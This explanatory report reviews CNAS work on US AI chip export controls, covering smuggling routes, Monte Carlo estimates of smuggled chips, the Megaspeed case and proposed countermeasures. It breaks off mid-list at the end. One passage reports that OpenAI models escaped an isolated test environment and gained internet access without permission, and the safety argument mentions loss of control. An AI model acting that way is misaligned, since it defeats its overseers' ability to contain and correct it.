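# Safety and competition arguments in CNAS work on AI chip export controls and smuggling

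## What the export controls are and who writes about them at CNAS

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. It does this through export controls, which are rules that forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules.

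Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, have estimated how many restricted chips are smuggled into China and proposed ways to tighten the export controls. They give two kinds of reason for wanting the controls to work: keeping the United States ahead of China in AI, and slowing or containing AI capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The two reasons often favour the same policy, but not always.

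### Chips and compute

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. To train it, a computer multiplies these numbers with pieces of training data, measures how far the result is from the right answer, adjusts the numbers and repeats the process. Running the finished model takes the same sort of arithmetic. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell series. Grunewald and Fist (2025) put Nvidia's share of the market at 80 to 95 percent in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*.

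No single chip can train a leading model. Manufacturers typically put eight in a server, and data centres link thousands of servers, so how fast chips exchange data matters as well as how fast they calculate. "Compute" is the usual word for the total computing power that a developer or country has to train, improve and run AI models.

CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) lists what a country gains from having more computing power. Its developers can train the most advanced AI systems, serve them to more users, and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. The last gain can compound, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

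CNAS cites an estimate that efficiency gains halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability every eight months, cutting it to an eighth in two years. But the most advanced models keep needing more compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can therefore reproduce an older model with fewer and fewer of them while falling further behind the newest models. So chip controls can delay the spread of a particular capability but probably can't prevent it for good.

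The Chinese company DeepSeek is the standard test case for whether the controls work. Many commentators took its R1 model as proof that the controls had failed, because R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and was released only a little over four months later. Grunewald and Fist disagree because DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia chips that it could buy legally until October 2023, and these were only 10 to 30 percent less powerful than the versions sold elsewhere. They also quote DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but bans on chip shipments were.

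Regulators also focus on compute because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, so a government can count them and, to some extent, restrict their movement. Ideas about how to build AI are harder to control because they spread through papers, conversations and departing employees.

### How a control works

The legal basis for the export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled goods and can require a licence to export them from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country.

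Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with US software or equipment, even if those goods never enter the United States. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes US equipment as currently irreplaceable in every chip factory in the world. The rule therefore also applies to foreign companies that want to compete with Nvidia.

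Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how BIS treats the applications. In 2022 it adopted a "presumption of denial" for the most advanced chips going to China, meaning that officials refuse applications by default. CSIS calls the result a ban in all but name.

Licensing depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chip is going. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, under the October 2023 version of the rules BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship an H100 to China or to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, but approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. It would decide case by case for a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company. The headquarters test has applied since November 2023. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026 confirming that the requirement was still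 in force, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face restrictions others in the same country do not. According to CSIS, the 2022 rules stopped all Chinese chip designers from having advanced AI chips made abroad, and stopped those on the Entity List from having any chips made abroad. A listed organisation can get around its restrictions by buying through a new company that isn't on the list. In 2015 the Obama administration blocked Intel from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military university, but the university bought Intel's latest processors through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them. Partly because of that record, the Biden administration stopped trying to separate military from civilian buyers and applied the chip controls to everyone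 operating in China.

The other obvious way to evade the controls is to re-export chips through a third country. Until November 2026, an exporter could generally ship H100s to a buyer in Malaysia without a licence, provided that no company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo was party to the deal. Sending the same chips on from Malaysia to China did require a licence, which BIS would almost certainly have refused, but by then someone outside the United States held the chips and might not apply for one. Most smuggling, or diversion, as CNAS authors use the terms, consists of a sale that looks lawful followed by an illegal shipment.

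### The rules since 2022

- October 7, 2022: BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips for China. They covered any chip that could both perform 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, by CSIS's account.
- October 17, 2023: Nvidia had answered the first rule with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and so fell below the line. BIS dropped the test of link speed. According to CSET, it looked instead at a chip's total performance, at its performance per unit of area, and at whether the designer meant it for data centres. It also extended the controls to 43 more countries.
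- January 15, 2025: In its last week the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced models, and capped the compute that most countries could import. On May 13, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. As GAO pointed out a year later, the framework was still legally in effect.
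- April 2025: The US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was selling legally in China. Grunewald and Fist cite a Reuters report that Nvidia had shipped a million of them in 2024.
- January 15, 2026: With BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency loosened the controls. For the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, it replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review.
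- November 19, 2026: BIS extended the controls to remote access, which means using chips in a data centre elsewhere over the internet. It had held since 2009 that providing computing power in this way was not an export, as Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), recounts. In the same rule BIS repealed most of the diffusion framework and, citing the risk of diversion, began to require licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

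### CNAS, its programmes and its authors

Two parts of CNAS produce its work on chips, and the June 2025 smuggling paper by Grunewald and Fist describes both. The Technology and National Security Program aims to help American and allied policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China" over new technologies. The AI Safety and Stability Project's subjects include catastrophic AI failures, the Defense Department's testing of AI, Chinese and Russian decision-making, and "compute governance", which means governing AI through control over chips.

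CNAS launched the safety project on August 17, 2022, seven weeks before the first chip controls. The launch announcement does not mention China. It concerns AI systems that fail in unexpected ways and military rivals who make each other less secure. Paul Scharre, then CNAS's director of studies, called the technology "powerful but brittle". Compute governance was already one of the project's three lines of work, but the announcement does not specify whom it should favour.

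By October 2026 the project had become CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, and its work on compute now aims "to preserve U.S. advantage and leverage in governing computing hardware" and, through that hardware, the most capable AI systems. This stated purpose combines competition and safety, but the new wording may not reflect a large change in priorities. The word "safety" fell out of favor in Washington in 2025, and a think tank that wants officials to read its reports has reason to follow their vocabulary. The project page still lists misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and loss of control among the risks it covers, along with those from US-China competition itself.

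Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds the project. It is among the largest funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI, so it presumably sees some safety value in research on chip controls. CNAS states that it keeps sole editorial control over what it publishes, so the grant is not good evidence of what any particular author thinks.

Nor does CNAS itself have a view. It takes no institutional positions, and its publications reflect the opinions of their authors alone. This is more than a formality here, because several of the main authors have their principal posts elsewhere or only a loose tie to CNAS:

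- Tim Fist worked as an engineer on AI chips and software for five years. He is an adjunct fellow at CNAS and, when the smuggling paper came out, directed emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, another think tank.
- Erich Grunewald, a former software engineer, wrote the smuggling paper with Fist while on the compute policy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.
- Janet Egan came from the Australian prime minister's department. CNAS's *Janet Egan*, her staff profile, gives as one of her subjects the use of compute to govern advanced AI. She has since moved from a full to an adjunct fellowship.
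- James Sanders, also an adjunct by 2026, studied trends in AI capabilities and infrastructure at the research group Epoch AI and had worked as a quantitative trader, according to CNAS's *James Sanders*.
- Paul Scharre, now executive vice president, is the most senior of them and has been with the safety project from the start.

### Two arguments and three questions

The competition argument for export controls is that they keep the United States ahead of China in AI. CNAS's report on global compute argues that the country that leads in deploying compute will have the most influence over the rules for its use, that early advantages will compound, and that American leadership will keep the technology in democratic hands and deny China a military edge. The argument is about how much compute American developers have relative to Chinese ones, and it does not depend on reducing the world's total.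 The same report favours selling more compute to friendly countries, so long as the most powerful systems stay with the United States and its closest allies.

The safety argument is that some AI capabilities could cause a catastrophe whoever holds them, and that export controls are justified because they slow those capabilities, contain them or make them governable. CNAS's primer on AI catastrophes (2024) separates the dangers of what new systems can do from the dangers of technical failure, which include loss of control over the system. An attacker using a model to design a pathogen is an example of the first, and a model escaping its operators is an example of the second. The harm does not depend on the developer's nationality in either case.

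Many texts contain both safety and competition arguments, and the word "security" covers both. Three questions help separate them: what harm does the author name, whose capability does the author want to limit, and would the argument still hold if the danger came from an American laboratory?

The US government's own case for the export controls is a competition argument, even though it includes concerns about weapons of mass destruction. CSET reports that in October 2023 BIS said it was worried about chips for training models with uses in advanced warfare, from autonomous combat systems to hypersonic missiles and cyber attacks. In this argument, the harm is a stronger Chinese military, and the aim is to limit the capability of China and other countries under US arms embargoes. One stated objective was to maintain US military leadership, so by the same reasoning an American laboratory that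 built these models for the Pentagon would not be a danger.

The diffusion framework is harder to classify. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" and allow exports to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. The harm at issue was misuse, and the limits applied to most of the world. But the framework governed exports, so an American company would not have needed a licence to train a dangerous model at home.

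Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with extinction risk from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that governments jointly halt the development of dangerous capabilities until it can resume without catastrophic risk. Their argument applies equally to laboratories in California and Beijing.

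The third question has already come up in practice. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and gained access to the internet without permission. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan wrote about the incident in a CNAS commentary, *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot*. No export control could have prevented it, because the models and the company were both American. The safety argument for export controls therefore needs a further premise, such as that a few frontier developers are easier to supervise than many, or that an American lead would give American companies time to be careful.

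## How chips are smuggled into China and how CNAS estimated the number

The safety and competition arguments for the export controls both assume that the controls keep chips out of China. Smugglers get some through, and the effect on each argument depends on how many. Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the CNAS figures come from a model that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist built from news reports, online advertisements and a good deal of judgement.

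### An order for 2,400 chips

The Information, a technology news site, published one of the most detailed public accounts of a smuggling operation. Its reporters interviewed eight smugglers in 2024, along with Nvidia employees and distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. Grunewald and Fist retell one of the cases, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, then the most advanced AI chip Nvidia sold, for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip.

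1. The company gave the order to a broker in Malaysia.
2. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, so that the buyer looked Malaysian.
3. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there when they arrived, in case Nvidia sent staff to inspect them.
4. Some weeks later, the chips left the data centre for China.

The real buyer was in China, so the sale needed a licence from the start, and the shell company existed to hide this. Setting up such a company online costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, but investigators can take years to find out what it does.

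*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas 2024) divides smuggling into four stages: procuring chips, evading customs, leaving port and transshipping through other countries. The Malaysian broker put most of the effort into procurement. Other smugglers rely more on deceiving customs, for instance by labelling servers as tea or toys. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often ship servers to Hong Kong and then take them over the border to Shenzhen.

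Inspections are easier to defeat than one might expect. In his 2025 *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen cites a later investigation by The Information, which reported that when smugglers heard an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other equipment.

Nvidia typically sells its chips to companies such as Supermicro and Dell, which build them into servers and sell the servers, sometimes through several layers of distributors and resellers. For large orders, Nvidia often negotiates with the server maker and the buyer together. One smuggler claimed to get thousands of chips through "strong personal relationships" with sales staff at the server makers. Supermicro has said it follows all US export control requirements.

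The law gives these companies little reason to look further down the supply chain. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew, but Grunewald and Fist cite reports that it is reluctant to do so. A company that does the minimum checks and learns nothing is therefore fairly safe from penalties.

The US government is poorly placed to count smuggled chips. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what its agents can investigate inside China. Independent researchers traced smuggled Western chips in Russian weapons only because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the weapons and let the researchers examine them, and nobody in China has a similar reason to let them into a data centre.

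### The forecast and the estimate

Fist and Grunewald made their first forecast in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023), which drew on a longer study, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They had little evidence beyond press reports of small underground markets in Shenzhen and a video on Chinese social media of someone with four H100s. They guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand, and thought most smugglers were independent entrepreneurs.

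For later years, CNAS forecast that if people linked to China made a concerted effort, they could probably smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, though its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. In 2023 it asked readers to take these numbers mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible". In 2025 it described its forecast for 2024 as a 50 percent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled.

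In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, eleven times the middle of the earlier forecast. The number rose partly because the concerted smuggling effort had begun by then. Allen reports that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, and that industry sources described large H100 operations by early 2024. But both numbers come from the same authors and the same kind of simulation, so neither is much of a check on the other.

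CNAS also compared the smuggled chips with all the AI compute that China acquired in 2024. Its median estimates were that smuggling supplied 10 percent of the new compute for training models (range 1 to 40 percent) and 6 percent of the new compute for running them (range 1 to 30 percent). The rest came from the million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped that year and from Huawei's Ascend chips. CNAS estimated the number of Ascends from reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made 2 to 3 million silicon dies for them. Each finished chip needs two dies and about a quarter of the assemblies fail, which leaves 750,000 to 1.125 million chips, in addition to those made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. These figures are also rough, so errors in any of them would affect the percentages.

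### The evidence behind the estimate

Grunewald and Fist give four lines of argument, two of which concern motive and opportunity. Chinese traders have a record of moving restricted American goods. They shipped over $570 million of US chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before. Chinese developers also prefer American chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which the hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China. This evidence makes smuggling likely, but it doesn't show whether the number of smuggled chips is closer to 10,000 or 100,000.

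The third line of evidence is journalism. Besides the $120 million order, reporters described one worth $103 million. Authorities in Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up said there were more than 100,000 H100s in China. Smuggled chips also arrived within weeks and cost little more than legal ones in the United States, which is hard to explain if only a small number were getting through.

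For the fourth line the authors did their own search. They ran automated queries on the forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao, then checked by hand whether each result claimed to offer a controlled chip. They found 132 listings, of which 57 were for servers and 75 for single cards. On Baidu Tieba some sellers gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be

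57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips,

which is evidently the source of the paper's "around 100,000" as of December 2024.

This number is weak, and Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Some listings are probably fake or for counterfeit goods. The calculation applies an average from one forum to sellers on two other sites who gave no figure, but sellers who state their stock may well have more than those who don't. Brokers can also advertise chips that they don't have but could get from the same distributor, in which case the total counts the same chips several times. The total also misses large purchases, because a buyer who wants thousands of chips will negotiate directly with a supplier. Grunewald and Fist conclude only that the listings are evidence of a smuggling market. Even an accurate total would count the chips in stock on one date, whereas the estimate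 is of the number smuggled in a year.

### The model

CNAS estimated the number of smuggled chips with a Monte Carlo simulation. For each uncertain quantity, such as the number of sellers, the modeller specifies a range and the probability of each value in it. A computer draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies the values to get a number of smuggled chips, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is, given the inputs.

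Grunewald and Fist simulate two ways of smuggling. In pathway one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. The Malaysian order is an example of this pathway, although it was unusually large. In pathway two, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia buys chips in bulk from server makers or Nvidia, keeps some to serve customers and diverts the rest.

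| Pathway | Input | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One | Vendors selling controlled chips into China | 38 to 150 |
| One | Chips sold per vendor per month | 17 to 1,000 |
| Two | Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 |
| Two | Chips each one orders per year | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Two | Share of those chips diverted | 40 to 99 percent |

CNAS based its estimate of the number of vendors on a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that about 70 sellers in China were openly advertising controlled chips. CNAS's own searches found a similar number, and it assumed the true number could be as low as half or as high as double that. The Journal's reporters could verify only 25 of the 70, which is below the bottom of the model's range.

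For pathway two, CNAS found about ten suitable cloud companies in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. It assumed that at most a quarter of these roughly 40 companies were smuggling, which gives the maximum of ten. It set the limit of 100,000 chips because bigger orders tend to get into the news.

### Working pathway one by hand

Pathway one yields about 7,800 chips a year (38 × 17 × 12) if every input is at its lowest, and 1.8 million if every input is at its highest. The central estimate depends on how the inputs are distributed between these extremes. Appendix A of the paper gives a 90 percent confidence interval for the vendors and a plain range for the monthly sales, and refers readers to an online notebook for more detail.

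A reasonable guess is that both inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which half the central value is as likely as double. The authors describe their uncertainty about the vendors in just this way. If the monthly range is a 90 percent interval as well, the median of each input is the square root of the product of its two ends:

- Vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- Chips per vendor per month: √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130.4
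- Chips per year: 75.5 × 130.4 × 12 ≈ 118,000

The same method gives a median of about 63,000 for pathway two. The authors assign a 75 percent chance to pathway one alone and 20 percent to both together. They assign the remaining 5 percent to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which they model as noise. Combining the first two scenarios with these weights, without the noise, gives a median of about 140,000, the same as the published median.

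So the guess about the distributions is probably close in the middle, but it fits less well at the top. It puts a little over 5 percent of outcomes above a million chips, while the paper's range stops at "several hundred thousand".

Most of the uncertainty in pathway one comes from monthly sales per vendor, which account for about nine-tenths of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The number of vendors adds little to it by comparison. If the top of the monthly range were 300 chips instead of 1,000, the median for pathway one would fall from 118,000 to about 65,000.

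This input also has the thinnest evidence. According to Grunewald and Fist, news reports suggest that the average vendor sold about 200 controlled chips a year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of their range. The median vendor in the reconstruction above sells nearly eight times as many. At 200 chips a year each, seventy vendors would sell 14,000, a tenth of the published median.

The CNAS paper defends the higher range by citing a long tail of large deals, including single transactions of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and reports of regular monthly orders in the hundreds. It concedes that reporters are more likely to notice big orders, but adds that the most professional smugglers may have escaped notice.

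The long tail justifies the change only if the "average" of 200 leaves out the largest deals. A total is the number of vendors times the mean, and a true mean would already include those deals. But with three transactions of that size in the sample, it would take dozens of very small sellers to bring the mean down to 200. The 200 is more likely a typical value that excludes the largest deals, in which case some upward correction is right. The size of that correction is a matter of judgement, and the headline number depends heavily on it.

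### Does the evidence support 100,000?

Grunewald and Fist state the same conclusion with varying confidence. Early in the paper, they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips entered China in 2024. A few pages later, they call it "more likely than not" that the number exceeded 100,000. In their conclusion, they put the number at "tens or even hundreds of thousands".

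Only the two weaker versions fit the model. Its distribution starts at 10,000 and has a median of 140,000, so much of it can fall below 100,000. In the reconstruction above, the chance of exceeding 100,000 is about 60 percent. That is decent support for a claim of "more likely than not," but most people wouldn't call it strong.

The other methods of reaching 100,000 also add little support for that estimate. CNAS doesn't trust the calculation it used to get that figure from the listings, and the founder's estimate is one person's opinion. CNAS also expects that it underestimated the difficulties of smuggling, because it modelled only ways for smuggling to succeed.

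The low end of the range, 10,000 chips, may also be too low. The three large transactions add up to 9,200 chips. At $50,000 a chip, the Singapore case would add about 7,800 if the allegations are right and all of the money was for chips. According to Allen, each of eight networks showed The Information evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million, which would mean at least 16,000 chips at that price. The true total could be 10,000 only if reporters had found every smuggled chip and somewhat overstated the number. In June 2025, it was safe to conclude that several tens of thousands of chips had been smuggled, and reasonably likely that the total was more than 100,000.

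### Later counts

Later evidence mostly suggests higher numbers. Reuters' *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* (2025) relays a July 2025 Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. At $50,000 each, that would be 20,000 chips, many of them Blackwell B200s. Quartz reported that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, though this doesn't prove that they had them.

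The most thorough later estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip more powerful than an H100 counts as more than one. Epoch AI first added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting, and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then allowed for undetected smuggling. Its 90 percent interval for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China.

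This is better evidence than the CNAS model was based on, because the lower end comes from specific cases. But it doesn't establish how many chips were smuggled in 2024, because it covers everything up to the end of 2025 and smuggling probably grew after 2024.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview CSET published in October 2026, cites another estimate, that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner does not say who made it. Her interviewee, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, mentions two groups that have built statistical models of the total, Epoch AI and CNAS. The CNAS model covers only 2024, so the estimate is probably Epoch AI's. It is also compatible with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents. The two would match if the average smuggled chip had about one and a half times the power of an H100, which is plausible for a mix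 of H100s and Blackwells. If so, the 450,000 figure is Epoch AI's estimate in another unit and should not count as a third estimate.

Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg, of which outsiders see only the part above the water. Whether 50 or 90 percent is hidden makes a big difference. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that investigators had found a little under half of the smuggled compute by early 2026. The large cases known in mid-2025 came to around a tenth of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024. Some of that gap exists because prosecutors brought more cases in between. But neither group can observe the hidden share, and both estimates depend on it.

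### Prosecutions and Nvidia's denials

American prosecutors have since publicly described some of the methods. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, accused of smuggling "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". "Billions" implies at least $2 billion, which would buy 40,000 chips at $50,000 each.

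EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes companies that looked legitimate, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods, much as smugglers had described to reporters two years earlier. One case involves an inspection of 2,107 servers. At the usual eight chips each, they would hold nearly 17,000 chips, more than the middle of the 2023 forecast for a whole year.

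Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being smuggled into China. It responded to early reports by saying that it insists on strict compliance from its partners and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) traces the denials to May 2025, when Nvidia was publicly at odds with the AI company Anthropic over exports.

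Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, changed that position in December 2026. House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than eleven hours on December 1. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he acknowledged to them that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said Nvidia had not known. Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he said the chips were diverted after Nvidia had sold them to computer makers. He also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

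The admission ends the argument over whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't help with the estimates, because Huang gave no number.

### Megaspeed

The hearings happened largely because of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In three years it had grown from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN report summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026).

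Much of what the public knows about Megaspeed's ownership and finances comes from the New York Times. Chris McGuire, a specialist on China and technology, reviews that reporting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In November 2023, Megaspeed's ownership passed from a holding company owned by one of its executives to a newly formed Singaporean company. Three weeks earlier, BIS had extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Four days after the transfer, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

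Megaspeed had no customers at the time and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then secured Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers shipped the chips without a licence because Megaspeed was nominally a Singaporean company.

The official timeline comes from the Departments of Commerce and Justice. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

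McGuire adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The controls did not stop chip sales to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States.

How hard the government pursued the case is disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, relays an allegation in the New York Times that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after an Nvidia lawyer intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a Justice Department request. The two departments presented their statement as correcting inaccurate reporting, but they did not mention the lawyer, and both accounts could be true.

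On November 23, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. From then on they would need a licence for any item under US export rules, and BIS would by default refuse to grant one. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not state that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Malaysia advised its data centres not to host or serve the seven companies (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026).

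GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026) reports that Huang resigned over the affair in November and that the board voted unanimously on November 23 to restore him as president, chief executive and director. The board's own investigation was still open. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

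News coverage often conflates several legally distinct accusations against Megaspeed. If it sent chips to China, that was smuggling in the ordinary sense. If it was a Chinese company with a Singaporean front, the sellers needed a licence even for chips that never left Southeast Asia. If it only rented computing power to Alibaba from data centres outside China, that was remote access, which BIS did not restrict until November 2026. Senators pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire considers his answers evasive. Without knowing that number and where the chips are now, nobody outside the investigation can say how much of Megaspeed's hardware to include in an estimate of smuggling.

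The Megaspeed case also bears on the weakest part of the CNAS model, its treatment of pathway two, in which a real cloud company buys chips in bulk and diverts some of them. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers used this pathway on a large scale in 2024. If investigators find that Megaspeed did so that year, the estimate of the number of smuggled chips was probably too low. Treating pathway two as certain and leaving the other inputs unchanged raises the reconstructed median from about 140,000 chips to somewhat over 200,000.

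## What CNAS authors proposed against smuggling and what was adopted

Grunewald and Fist followed their June 2025 estimate with six recommendations: stricter checks by chip sellers, notice to BIS of large foreign transfers, location verification, help from the intelligence agencies, rewards for informants and a bigger budget for BIS. In the last two and in location verification, they endorsed measures that others had already proposed. Senators had introduced a whistleblower bill in April, members of both chambers had introduced a location verification bill in May, and the White House had asked for the extra money. The paper may still have helped those measures advance.

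### The BIS budget

BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $55 million also pays for enforcement against Russia and other countries. Smugglers also don't spend all their profits on evading BIS, and they hardly need to, because shell companies are cheap to set up.

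BIS also has few people to send abroad. It makes about 1,500 checks a year on foreign buyers, according to IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, while American companies export millions of controlled items.

Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to grant the White House's request of $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, up 64 percent from $191 million. They argue that the increase would pay for itself if BIS collected penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, 1.5 percent of their median estimate for 2024. The penalties would need to average about $58,000 a chip. Their precedent for large fines is the $300 million penalty BIS imposed on Seagate in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei.

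Seagate, however, is a large American company that can pay a fine, which a Malaysian shell company that has already sent its chips to China probably can't do. The argument therefore works best if BIS fines the server makers and distributors who sold to the shell company. BIS has reportedly been reluctant to fine them without proof that they knew about the smuggling.

The request was still before Congress when the CNAS paper came out. Money may not be the only constraint. CSET's *export controls* page describes a later Bloomberg article on how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow even exports that the government wants.

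### Stricter checks by sellers

Some chip companies already did more than the law required to keep their products out of Russia. They scanned orders automatically, verified customers' addresses, banned resale by contract and audited distributors. Grunewald and Fist think these measures help but are not enough, because most smuggling probably happens after distributors sell the chips.

CNAS authors want Nvidia to check every substantial purchase and to refuse to supply partners who don't do the same. Nvidia and other exporters would give BIS their plans for these checks in confidence, and BIS would periodically verify that the companies were following them. Nvidia would bear much of the cost, but it earned $30 billion in fiscal year 2024 and had more willing buyers than chips, so it could afford to turn some away.

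Nvidia adopted much of this in November 2026, during the Megaspeed scandal:

- It made monitoring a condition of official partner status for cloud companies in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.
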